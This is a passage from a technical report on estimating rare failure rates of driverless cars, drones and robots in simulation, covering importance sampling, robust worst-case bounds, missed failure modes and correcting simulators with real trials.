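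Suppose that in a simulation, overlooking a vehicle causes 1.0 rear-end and 0.2 side-on crashes per million miles, and overlooking a red light causes 0.2 rear-end and 0.8 side-on crashes. The simulated totals are then 1.2 rear-end and 1.0 side-on crashes per million miles, but the recorded rates are 1.74 and 1.26. Multiplying the probability of the first error by 1.5 and that of the second by 1.2 makes the simulated rates match the recorded ones, since 1.5 × 1.0 + 1.2 × 0.2 = 1.74 and 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 1.26.

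This calculation assumes that crashes rise in proportion to errors. The assumption fails if, for example, a crash happens only when two drivers make the same error at once. Making that error 1.5 times as likely then makes the crash 2.25 times as likely. Liu and colleagues say that proportionality holds "only locally", so they rerun the simulation with the new probabilities, recalculate the factors and repeat. Because each round checks the prediction against a new simulation, the assumption probably affects how quickly the fit settles more than its final result.

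A bigger weakness is that different sets of errors can produce the same crash totals. Many short lapses might cause as many rear-end crashes between human drivers as a few long ones. A driverless car that keeps a large gap might avoid nearly all the crashes from short lapses but few of those from long ones. The researchers can't determine from crash records alone which set of errors to use, but the car's estimated crash rate depends on that choice.

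According to the preprint, Liu and colleagues used five years of Michigan data to set the error probabilities in their simulated human traffic. They report that the simulation has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the same data, and say that this confirms its fidelity. The agreement shows that the fitting worked, but a test of fidelity would need crashes that weren't used in the fitting. The researchers had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

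A simulation that matches the number and types of real crashes may still misrepresent how each crash unfolds. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared simulated crashes with reconstructed real ones. In the real crashes, drivers braked increasingly hard during the last four seconds. In two earlier crash generators, the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating into the car under test. A driver who brakes late gives that car more room to escape than one who never brakes, so such generators can make the car seem less safe than it is. Peng and colleagues used real crash trajectories to guide their simulated crashes and came closer to the real braking pattern, but they didn't estimate a failure rate.

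### Making dangerous traffic more common

At three crashes per million miles, a car as safe as a human driver would need about 33 million simulated miles to produce 100 crashes. The Driving Intelligence Test therefore uses importance sampling. At each time step, it scores every manoeuvre $u$ that a nearby vehicle could make in situation $s$:

$$V(u \mid s) = P(u \mid s)\; P(\text{crash} \mid s, u).$$

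Each manoeuvre's score has two factors: how often a human driver would make it and the chance that it would cause a crash. To estimate that chance, the researchers assume that the car under test would react like a human driver. They add up the scores for each vehicle and make dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the vehicle with the highest total. All the other vehicles drive normally.

The formula printed in the paper multiplies a share of the vehicle's total score by 3,000, which would give probabilities above one. The preprint's version makes more sense. It multiplies the probability of a collision-causing manoeuvre by 3,000, up to a limit of 0.1 at junctions and 0.01 elsewhere. If a driver would run a particular red light with probability 10⁻⁵, for example, the test raises this to 0.03. Running the light then has a weight of 1/3,000, and stopping has a weight of 0.99999/0.97, or about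 1.03. The weights in each run are multiplied together, and counting each crash by the resulting weight gives the crash rate for the simulated human traffic. This weighting can't correct for differences between the simulated traffic and traffic on real roads.

### How an open-source driving system did

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software meant to drive without human supervision under set conditions. It drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. They estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one in about 330 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate.

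Any plausible error in $P_0$ is probably too small to close such a large gap. If dangerous behaviour by other drivers were ten times rarer on real roads than in the simulation, and every crash depended on it, the software would still crash about 100 times as often as the average human driver. For a car whose estimated crash rate was 20% below the human rate, a much smaller error could change the conclusion about whether it was safer than a human driver. At the crash rate found here, ordinary simulation would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so this result is little evidence of how well the method works for a car as safe as a human driver.

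The estimate covers only part of what could go wrong. The researchers gave the software the true positions of all other road users, so perception errors couldn't cause crashes. According to the preprint, they also excluded laps in which the car got stuck. One fault they found made the car stop permanently in a roundabout after a small intrusion by another vehicle, and the developers have since fixed it. On a real road, stopping there could cause a crash.

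The same study includes a Behavioral Competency Test, whose results don't depend on how common each situation is. The test puts the software through 14 kinds of situation at several levels of difficulty, and a single collision in any kind means failing it. Autoware.Universe passed six of the 14. It collided in 79% of runs where a pedestrian crossed the road outside a crosswalk, and in 71% of runs where an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane. Both problems need fixing, however often these situations occur on the road.

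Avoiding probabilities still requires choosing conditions. The preprint also reported six passes out of 14, but four individual verdicts differ between the two versions, with two changing from pass to fail and two from fail to pass. The number of test cases also changed for three of those four.

### Setting the conditions as a requirement

In their test of commercial truck software, Warner and colleagues set an upper limit on sensor noise because real noise has a complicated, lopsided distribution that is expensive to measure and differs between hardware configurations. If the other vehicle is $x$ metres away along the road and $y$ metres to the side, the errors follow normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations

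$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625\,y + 0.2$$

in metres. At 40 m ahead and 4 m to the side, the standard deviations are 1.8 m and about 0.23 m.

Setting a limit replaces an unknown probability with a requirement that a manufacturer can check. But a sensor can meet a limit on standard deviation and still be less safe than the one in the simulation. Suppose a sensor is perfect on 999 readings out of 1,000 and wrong by 20 m on the other. Its standard deviation is only about 0.63 m, well inside a limit of 2 m. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m would produce an error of 20 m less than once in 10²² readings, so the simulation would almost certainly never show the effect of such an error.

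Persistent errors also matter. If the noise is independent between readings, a planner can cut a standard deviation of 2 m to 0.63 m by averaging ten readings. A sensor that always places the other vehicle 1 m too far away has a smaller typical error, but averaging doesn't remove it. A safe requirement would therefore also have to limit rare large errors and persistent ones.

Engineers can set requirements only for things they control, such as how noisy a sensor can be, and not for how other people drive. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has the same limitation, because it has to assume how hard the car in front can brake.

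### Why the confidence interval doesn't widen

However engineers obtain $P_0$, the usual confidence interval takes it as correct. The error of an estimate $\hat p$ has two parts:

$$\hat p - p_{\text{real}} = \underbrace{(\hat p - p)}_{\text{too few runs}} + \underbrace{(p - p_{\text{real}})}_{\text{wrong } P_0}.$$

Here $p$ is the exact failure probability under $P_0$, and $p_{\text{real}}$ is the failure probability on the road. The interval describes only the error due to too few runs.

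Suppose a car's failure probability under $P_0$ is 10⁻⁶ per trip, and 95% of its failures occur in heavy spray from other vehicles. If heavy spray is really ten times as common as in $P_0$, then

$$p_{\text{real}} \approx 10 \times 0.95\times10^{-6} + 0.05\times10^{-6} = 9.55\times10^{-6}.$$

The simulated rate is nearly ten times too low. With a relative error of 5%, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. With 100 times as many runs, the interval would narrow to between 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, which would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

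Better records of operating conditions would help, and they are easier to collect than records of failures. In the earlier example, a car meets sun glare on 1 trip in 100 and crashes on 1 trip in 10,000. Recording 10,000 trips would capture about 100 with glare, enough to estimate how often glare occurs to within about 10%. Observing 100 crashes would take about a million trips. This is the main reason a simulation can show more than the same amount of real driving.

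The advantage disappears if the dangerous condition is itself very rare. If a condition appears only four times in the records, the estimate of its frequency is uncertain by about 50%. If that condition causes most of the failures, the estimated failure rate is at least as uncertain, however many runs the engineers simulate.

### The worst case over nearby distributions

One response is to report the highest failure probability that any distribution close to $P_0$ would give. *Close* needs a definition, and a common one uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

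$$D(Q \,\|\, P_0) = \int q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)}\,dx,$$

which is zero if $Q$ and $P_0$ are the same and grows as they move apart. The engineers choose an allowance $\eta$ and consider every $Q$ with $D(Q\,\|\,P_0) \le \eta$.

The worst of these distributions makes all failing runs more common by the same factor and all safe runs less common by the same factor. Any other way to reach the same failure probability would use up more of the allowance. The worst-case probability $\bar p$ is therefore the solution above $p$ of

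$$\bar p\,\log\frac{\bar p}{p} + (1-\bar p)\log\frac{1-\bar p}{1-p} = \eta.$$

For $p$ = 10⁻⁶ and $\eta$ = 0.01, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁻³, or 1,600 times the original estimate. At that value, log(1,600) is about 7.4, so the first term is 0.0016 × 7.4, or about 0.0118. The second term is about −0.0016, so the sum is 0.0102, slightly above the allowance of 0.01.

An allowance of 0.01 is fairly small. If $P_0$ described a single normally distributed input, shifting its mean by 0.14 standard deviations would use the whole allowance. The table gives the worst case for smaller allowances, again with $p$ = 10⁻⁶.

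| Allowance | Equivalent shift of one normal input, in standard deviations | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.000014 | 0.005 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

To keep the worst case within ten times the estimate, the engineers would need to know that input's average to within about 0.005 standard deviations, and few could claim such precision about the behaviour of human drivers.

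The bound also differs little between systems with very different failure probabilities. With an allowance of 0.01, a system with $p$ = 10⁻⁹ has a worst case of about 8 × 10⁻⁴. This is about half the bound for the other system, whose failure probability under $P_0$ is 1,000 times higher.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, describes a result by Hu and Hong. Requiring a failure probability to stay below a limit for every distribution within a given Kullback-Leibler divergence of $P_0$ is equivalent to setting a stricter limit under $P_0$ alone. If the allowed divergence is 0.01, a limit of 1.6 × 10⁻³ becomes about 10⁻⁶, and a limit of 10⁻⁵ becomes about 10⁻⁴⁴⁰, which no simulation could confirm.

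These bounds are so high because the worst-case distribution puts the entire error in $P_0$ on the failing runs. A real modelling error is unlikely to do that. For example, if engineers underestimate how often it rains, they underestimate it for safe trips as well.

### Narrower allowances

The bound is more useful if engineers can specify the kind of error that worries them. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) treats each set of nearby distributions as a stress test for one type of error in the tail, the range of rare and extreme values, and gives a general method for building a set to match a chosen type. *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling* (2021) proves that the worst case becomes less pessimistic when there is a limit on how far the probabilities of rare events may vary.

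The simplest limit is on the ratio between the two densities. If no run is more than $c$ times as likely in reality as under $P_0$, then

$$p_{\text{real}} = \int_{\text{failures}} q(x)\,dx \;\le\; c\int_{\text{failures}} p_0(x)\,dx = c\,p.$$

With $c$ = 10 and $p$ = 10⁻⁶, the worst case is 10⁻⁵, about 160 times lower than the bound with a Kullback-Leibler allowance of 0.01.

$c$ is hard to justify for a whole run. Suppose engineers are sure that, at each step, no disturbance is more than 10% more likely than they assumed. Over the pendulum's 20 steps, a run can then be up to 1.1²⁰, or 6.7, times as likely as they assumed. Over the F-16 model's 200 steps, the ratio can reach 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, which makes the bound useless. A limit of this kind works better for conditions that stay fixed throughout a run, such as the weather.

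Another option is to measure how far the modelled conditions would have to move to match the real ones. In the earlier drone example, the drone crashes if a gust is at least 4 standard deviations above average, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If every gust could be up to 0.1 standard deviations stronger than the model assumes, the probability would rise only to 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. A bound on the Wasserstein distance limits only the average movement, so a few gusts can move a long way if the rest stay the same. With an average movement of 0.001 standard deviations, the probability of a crash can rise to about 1.4 × 10⁻³.

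The kind of allowance can therefore matter more than its size. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and $f$-divergence* (2021) likewise warns that this choice may strongly influence the worst-case tail. Wasserstein allowances have a clear advantage because they can include conditions that have zero probability under $P_0$, which Kullback-Leibler allowances always exclude. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) also favors Wasserstein allowances for rare events.

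### Finding the assumptions that matter

Sensitivity analysis asks a more modest question than worst-case estimation, namely how much the estimate changes if one assumption changes. It often needs no new simulations, because engineers can give the failing runs new weights under the altered distribution. If a rare condition is present in a share $s$ of the failures and turns out to be $k$ times as common as assumed, the failure probability changes by a factor of about

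$$1 + s\,(k-1).$$

Heavy spray is present in 95% of failures, so a tenfold error in its estimated frequency multiplies the failure probability by 9.55. The same error multiplies it by only 1.18 for a condition present in 2% of failures. The engineers should therefore focus on measuring how often heavy spray occurs. A regulator would also learn more from failure rates reported for several plausible frequencies than from a narrow interval around one of them.

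Reweighting simulation runs works only for conditions that the simulation includes. If none of the runs contains a flooded road, reweighting them cannot show how flooding affects the failure rate.

### Conditions seen once or never

Sceptics can argue that many real failures come from such conditions. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than a normal distribution would suggest. Suppose the drone's gusts follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, scaled to have the same average and standard deviation as the normal one. The chance of a gust more than 2 standard deviations above average is then 2.5% instead of 2.3%, a difference few wind records would reveal. But the chance of one more than 4 standard deviations above average is 0.18% instead of 0.0032%, so the drone crashes 56 times as often as the normal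 model predicts.

Evidence also suggests that unusual conditions aren't the main problem for driverless cars today. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which found that over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Autoware.Universe's collisions with crossing pedestrians are further evidence of this.

This weakens the argument from heavy tails less than it seems to. A crash can look ordinary in a report because the form has no box for what caused the car's error. Unusual conditions may also be more dangerous than their share of crashes suggests. If they make up 2% of driving and 10% of crashes, a mile in them is more than five times as dangerous as an ordinary mile. As developers fix the common failures, a larger share of the remaining ones will come from rare conditions. The heavy tail therefore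 matters most for the systems with the lowest claimed failure rates.

Engineers can roughly estimate from operating records how often a system will meet a kind of situation the records don't contain. I. J. Good published a formula for this, which he credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a million recorded miles contain 50 kinds of situation that occurred only once, the chance of meeting a new kind is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per mile. If the car crashes in 1% of new situations, these situations add about 5 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile.

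That is a sixth of the human crash rate in Michigan, so a developer could compare the car with human drivers but could not support a claim of 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile. With a heavy tail, recording more miles lowers the rate of new situations only slowly. If 100 times as many miles contain ten times as many situations seen only once, the rate falls by a factor of only ten. At that rate of improvement, the developer would need about 2.5 billion recorded miles to bring crashes from new situations down to 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the total would still exceed 10⁻⁸ if crashes had any other cause.

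The 1% is also a guess. Engineers can't simulate a situation they have never thought of, so they can't measure how often the car crashes in one. They can try to make the car recognise when a situation is unfamiliar and slow down or stop. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a similar check on the taxiing airplane's camera images, which lowered the calculated failure probabilities. If a detector caught 90% of new situations and the car then always stopped safely, the 5 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁸.

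But the 90% raises the same difficulty as the 1%, because engineers can measure a detector only on situations they already have. Stopping isn't always safe either, especially on a highway, and a detector that is too sensitive would cause many unnecessary stops. The detector is more dependable as a source of data, because each alarm in service gives engineers a recording of a condition that $P_0$ may have left out or given too low a probability. They can add that condition to the simulation before the next estimate.

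## Whether an estimate can miss a kind of failure and still look precise

Even if $P_0$ is exactly right, importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate with a small reported error. This happens when the proposal distribution, from which the tester draws runs, almost never produces one kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare outputs, calls this problem under-coverage.

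### A car with two ways to crash

Suppose a car hits a vehicle that cuts in on 1 trip in a million, and hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van on 9 trips in a million. Its failure probability is 10⁻⁵. A tester trains a proposal on cut-in crashes alone. Half of the proposal's runs end in a cut-in crash, but only one in a billion ends in a pedestrian crash. If all crashes of one kind have the same weight, the weights are

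$$w_{\text{cut-in}} = \frac{10^{-6}}{0.5} = 2\times10^{-6}, \qquad w_{\text{pedestrian}} = \frac{9\times10^{-6}}{10^{-9}} = 9{,}000.$$

A batch of 10,000 runs contains about 5,000 cut-in crashes and almost certainly no pedestrian crash. The estimate is 5,000 × 2 × 10⁻⁶/10,000 = 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value, but the standard error calculated from the batch is only 1% of the estimate. Repeating the test twenty times would almost certainly not reveal the error. All twenty estimates would be within a few percent of 10⁻⁶, unless a batch contained a pedestrian crash, and the chance of even one of them containing one is 1 in 5,000.

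The estimator is still unbiased. About one batch in 100,000 contains a pedestrian crash, which adds 9,000/10,000 = 0.9 to that batch's estimate. The average over all batches is therefore

$$10^{-6} + 10^{-5}\times0.9 = 10^{-5}.$$

Nine tenths of this average comes from batches that a tester will almost never draw.

With this proposal, the true relative error of a 10,000-run estimate is about 28,500%, compared with 316% for plain Monte Carlo. Reducing the error to 10% would take 81 billion runs from this proposal but only 10 million from $P_0$. Yet the plain Monte Carlo result would look worse to the tester, since about 90% of batches of 10,000 runs would contain no crash, although a tester who gets an estimate of zero can at least tell that the test was too short.

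### Why the usual checks give no warning

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the share of the proposal's runs that fail, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the proposal's mix of failures differs from the real mix. For the car, the first term in the brackets is 1 and the second is about 810 million. But if a batch contains only cut-in crashes, all its failures have equal weights, so the second term appears to be zero. In their own small example, Yang and colleagues found that most batches missed the under-covered region and severely underestimated $\chi^2$.

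Another common check is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which estimates how many equally weighted runs a batch is worth. For the 5,000 cut-in crashes, it is 5,000, the highest value possible. One pedestrian crash would reduce it to about 1. A low value therefore reveals a problem, but a high value doesn't rule one out, because the formula uses only the weights in the batch.

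A tester can also check that the weights of all the runs, including the safe ones, average 1. Pedestrian crashes contribute only 9 × 10⁻⁶ to that average, so the tester could not notice if they were missing.

Arief, Bai and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021). Their system has one normally distributed input $X$ and fails if $X \ge \gamma$ or $X \le -k\gamma$. The proposal is a normal distribution centred at $\gamma$. As failures become rarer, the true relative variance grows exponentially with $\gamma$, while the relative variance a tester observes grows only in proportion to $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 4.75$ and $k = 0.9$, the two failure probabilities are close to the car's, and the proposal reaches the second failure mode about once in 10¹⁹ runs.

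The error also appears with standard methods. Arief and colleagues tested a two-input function with two separate groups of likely failures. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one group and estimated about half the true probability, usually with a reported error below 5%. It performed well with two normal distributions. Splitting, which doesn't use importance weights, still underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%. If all the early runs near one failure mode score worse than those near another, splitting can discard them before they reach a failure.

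Estimates can still be too low after more distributions are added to the proposal. In another test, the system had five inputs and failed at any point far enough from the origin. Failures were equally likely in every direction, and the total probability of failure was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. Cross-entropy proposals with 25, 50 and 75 normal distributions all gave estimates that were too low, although the larger mixtures came closer.

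### An upper bound from safe runs

Arief and colleagues avoid this underestimation by estimating the probability of a larger set that contains every failure. Apart from sampling error, the result is an upper bound on $p$, so the system may look more dangerous than it is but shouldn't look safer.

To build this set, they assume that making conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a safe run, so a safe run shows that all milder conditions are safe too. Suppose a drone meets two independent gusts, each with a normal distribution, and crashes if either is more than 4.5 standard deviations above average. The true failure probability is 6.8 × 10⁻⁶. If the drone survives a test with both gusts at 4 standard deviations above average, the tester can rule out a crash whenever neither gust is stronger than that. The remaining conditions have a probability of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is an upper bound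 on the failure probability and about nine times the true value. If the drone also survives both gusts at 4.4 standard deviations, the bound falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

With many inputs, the region that the safe runs rule out has a great many corners. The method therefore trains a small neural network to separate safe conditions from failures, then adjusts the network's threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside that region. An optimiser finds the most likely point among the conditions not labelled safe, excludes the area that this point covers, and repeats the search until nothing remains. The final proposal combines normal distributions centred on these points. The search can be exhaustive because it examines a small network with known weights instead of the black-box system.

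In a driving test, a car followed a human driver who changed the throttle at random every 4 seconds for a minute, giving 15 inputs. The region built directly from safe runs needed 5,644 points, while the network's version needed 42. Arief and colleagues calculate that about 1,000 simulations, or 400 seconds of computing, would be enough to assess whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo.

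The guarantee depends on the assumption about extreme conditions, and their evidence for it in the driving test is limited because they plotted only pairs of inputs, chosen from five of the 15, with the others held constant. The assumption may also be false for systems as simple as the pendulum. A strong push to the right can topple it, but an equally strong push to the left immediately afterwards may save it. The sequence with both pushes is at least as extreme at every step, yet it may be safe.

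An upper bound is also a poor way to compare two similar systems, since the one with the lower bound may fail more often. For this reason, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) returns to an ordinary estimate. It still uses a network to place the proposal, but runs the real system to decide which samples are failures. The paper reports needing over 600 times fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo for a traffic-sign classifier. However, the method loses the upper bound's guarantee, so its estimate can again be too low if the network misses a group of failures.

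### Mixing the proposal with $P_0$

A simpler safeguard is to draw some of the runs from $P_0$. If a share $\alpha$ comes from the trained proposal $q$ and the rest from $P_0$, the weight of any run is

$$w(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{\alpha\,q(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p_0(x)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.9, no weight can exceed 10, so one pedestrian crash can no longer add 0.9 to the estimate. But a batch of 10,000 runs, with about 1,000 now drawn from $P_0$, has only a 0.9% chance of containing a pedestrian crash. The other 99.1% of batches still give an estimate near 10⁻⁶.

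The limit on the weights makes it possible to calculate a reliable upper bound. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, published in April 2026, proves that with confidence $1-\beta$,

$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W_{\max}\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the observed variance of the weighted failures and $W_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. (The printed theorem puts the last term under the square root, but the proof does not.) This bound allows for failures that did not appear in the batch. For 10,000 runs of the car at 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.0086. The bound is valid, but 860 times the true failure probability. Reducing that term to 10⁻⁵ takes about 8.6 million runs, so most of the saving over plain Monte Carlo disappears.

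The experiments in that paper involve much more common failures. One estimates how often a car with adaptive cruise control fails to brake in time when its brakes are weaker than its designers assumed. The true rate was about 0.85%, and the importance-sampling bound approached it faster than the plain Monte Carlo bound did. The other uses a quadrotor with 12 state variables. With a million runs, the importance-sampling bound was 1.38% and the plain Monte Carlo bound was 1.43%, compared with a true rate of about 1.37%. The learned failure region missed some of the quadrotor's failures, but the bound still accounted for them because 85% of the runs came from the original distribution. Drawing so many runs from that distribution also kept the improvement over plain Monte Carlo small.

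Changing the proposal cannot remove this limit without further assumptions. If we divide all possible runs into a million groups, each with probability 10⁻⁶ under $P_0$, the probabilities that a proposal gives these groups must add up to 1, so at least one group has a probability of 10⁻⁶ or less under the proposal. If that group is a failure mode, the proposal is no more likely than plain Monte Carlo to find it. To guarantee a better result, testers need some knowledge of where failures can occur, such as the assumption about extreme conditions.

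### Exploring with a surrogate model

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* assumes instead that similar conditions usually have similar results. The method fits a surrogate model called a Gaussian process to the runs so far. For any untested condition, the surrogate predicts how likely the system is to fail and how uncertain that prediction is. Each round then adds three runs:

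- One explores a condition where the surrogate is very uncertain. At first the choice favours conditions that are common under $P_0$, but this preference fades.
- One refines the predicted boundary between safe and failing conditions.
- One samples the predicted failure region according to $P_0$.

The method estimates the failure probability by applying the final surrogate to a fine grid of conditions and adding up the probabilities of those the surrogate classifies as failures.

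The researchers tested each rule on a problem with two separate failure regions, one less likely than the other. These are the averages over five trials of 90 runs:

| Rule for choosing runs | Runs that failed | Relative error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure region only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

The rule that found the most failures gave a much worse estimate than exploration alone.

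The main application was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator generated the images from two inputs, the angle of the approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). The assumed distribution centred the angle on 3 degrees and made shorter distances more likely. The network failed if it did not find the runway in an image.

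The network failed 571 times in 999 runs, and the failures fell in several separate regions. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³ and settled after just over 400 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would have produced only about six failures in 999 runs. When the paper appeared in 2023, the method was already part of the evidence for certifying the aircraft's learned components with the US Federal Aviation Administration, alongside the standard procedures for aircraft software.

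The estimate is the chance of missing the runway in one image, not the chance of a failed landing. It does not cover changes in weather, time of day or roll angle. No reference value for the true failure probability was available either. The surrogate could miss a small failure region between the tested points, because it would predict that the region behaves like the safe points around it.

### Many inputs and long runs

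Exploration becomes much harder with more inputs. With two inputs, 999 runs are enough for a grid with about 31 values of each, but testing every combination of just two values for each of 20 inputs would take about a million runs. The surrogate's final calculation uses a grid of 500 × 500 points, and the same spacing for 20 inputs would require about 10⁵⁴ points.

With many inputs, the upper bound from safe runs remains valid if its assumption holds, but it can become very loose. Suppose a drone meets 20 gusts and crashes if their strengths, measured in standard deviations above average, add up to more than 20.1. The failure probability is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. A test with every gust at 1 standard deviation is safe and close to the limit, but the probability that no gust is stronger than that is only 3%, so this test alone would give an upper bound of 97%.

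Long runs also make it easier for a proposal to miss a failure mode, because small changes in probability at each step multiply. If a proposal halves the probability, at each of the pendulum's 20 steps, of the push needed for one kind of fall, that fall becomes about a million times rarer in its samples.

Mixing with $P_0$ still keeps the limit on the weights low in long runs, but only if the tester chooses between the two distributions once per run. With equal shares, the largest possible weight is 2, however long the run is. If the tester chooses again at every step, the limit doubles with each step, reaching about a million after the pendulum's 20 steps and about 10⁶⁰ after the F-16 model's 200.

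Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, use a related method that samples robot failures by moving from one failing set of disturbances to another. They apply it to nonlinear and black-box robots, but their error bounds are only for linear systems, which are simpler.

### What an evaluator should publish

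The proposal itself is the most useful thing to publish, in a form that lets others calculate its density for any run. They can then check it against failures from other sources, such as falsification searches or road tests. If a search found one of the car's pedestrian crashes, the crash's weight of 9,000 would reveal the gap in the proposal. These failures need to come from an independent method, because a search that collapsed onto one failure mode would miss the same failures as a proposal trained on its results.

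An evaluator should also report how many runs came directly from $P_0$, how many of them failed, and which failure modes those failures belonged to. If all $k$ failures from these runs belong to modes that the proposal covers well, the missing modes make up at most about $3/k$ of the failure probability, at 95% confidence. For 16 failures, about as many as the reference runs for OpenPilot would contain, the exact limit is 17%. This check is practical when $p$ is 10⁻⁴, but at 10⁻⁹ it would take about 16 billion runs to get 16 failures.

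For much rarer failures, comparing several methods is more informative than repeating one. In a driving test by Arief and colleagues, splitting and the simplest cross-entropy proposal each gave stable estimates, but a proposal with 64 normal distributions gave a higher one. Missing a failure mode usually makes an estimate too low, so Arief and colleagues took the disagreement as evidence that both lower estimates were wrong. Agreement between the methods would not have proved that each had found every failure mode.

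Evaluators can also test a method on problems with known answers. Yang and colleagues tested theirs on over 300 rare language-model outputs, and measured how many orders of magnitude the estimates were from the true probability in 95% of repeated runs. For outputs rarer than 10⁻⁷, this error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16, on the smaller of their two models. By the same measure, the proposal for the car would have an error of one order of magnitude, despite its reported standard error of 1%.

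## Whether a failure rate measured in simulation holds for the real machine

A simulator can draw its conditions from exactly the right environment distribution $P_0$ and still give the wrong failure rate, because it may get wrong what happens under those conditions. The real machine may fail where the simulated one succeeds because the simulated camera image lacks a reflection or the simulated object has too much friction. Some simulators also pause while the policy computes its next action, but the real world keeps moving. If that computation takes a tenth of a second, a gripper moving at 0.3 m/s travels 3 cm in the meantime, which is enough to miss a small object.

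Robot arms with learned policies are a good test of whether simulated failure rates hold for real machines. They fail in a large share of attempts, so a few dozen trials are enough to compare the two rates, and researchers can run those trials on the real arm because failures such as dropping a toy do little harm.

### Correcting a simulator with matched trials

A tester with many simulated runs and a few real ones can use the real ones to measure the simulator's error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with matched trials, in which the real robot and the simulated one attempt the same task with the same object in the same position. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the real robot fails in matched trial $i$ and 0 if it succeeds, and let $F_i$ be the same for the simulated robot. With $n$ matched trials and $N$ further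 simulated runs, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j}_{\text{simulated failure rate}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i)}_{\text{average real-minus-simulated difference}}.$$

Take 5,000 simulated runs, of which 8% fail, and 50 matched trials. The real robot fails 6 times. The simulator fails in 4 of those 6 trials and in none of the other 44. The difference is 1 in two trials and 0 in the rest, so it averages 4%, and the estimate is 8% + 4% = 12%. Its standard error is

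$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times0.92}{5{,}000}+\frac{0.04\times0.96}{50}}\approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points. The 50 real trials alone also give 12%, but with a standard error of 4.6 points. Getting that down to 2.8 would take about 135 real trials.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. Even an unlimited number of simulated runs would leave the standard error at nearly 2.8 points.

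The saving depends on the simulator failing in the *same* trials as the robot. In each row below, the robot fails in 6 of the 50 trials and the simulator fails in 4, so the estimate is always 12%.

| Trials in which both fail | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 4.9 points |
| 0 | 6.3 points |

With two or fewer shared failures, the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. In general, this estimator beats an estimate from the real trials alone only if the differences $Y_i - F_i$ vary less than the real results $Y_i$ do.

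A tester can limit how much a poor simulator worsens the estimate by multiplying the simulated terms by a factor between 0 and 1, a technique called a control variate. But the best factor depends on how strongly the simulated and real results are correlated, and estimating that from the same few trials can make the confidence interval too narrow. Badithela and colleagues tested this using one simulator in place of the real robot, so that they could check the estimates. Their results suggest that control-variate intervals can miss the true average more often as testers add simulated runs.

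### A robot arm and 120 objects

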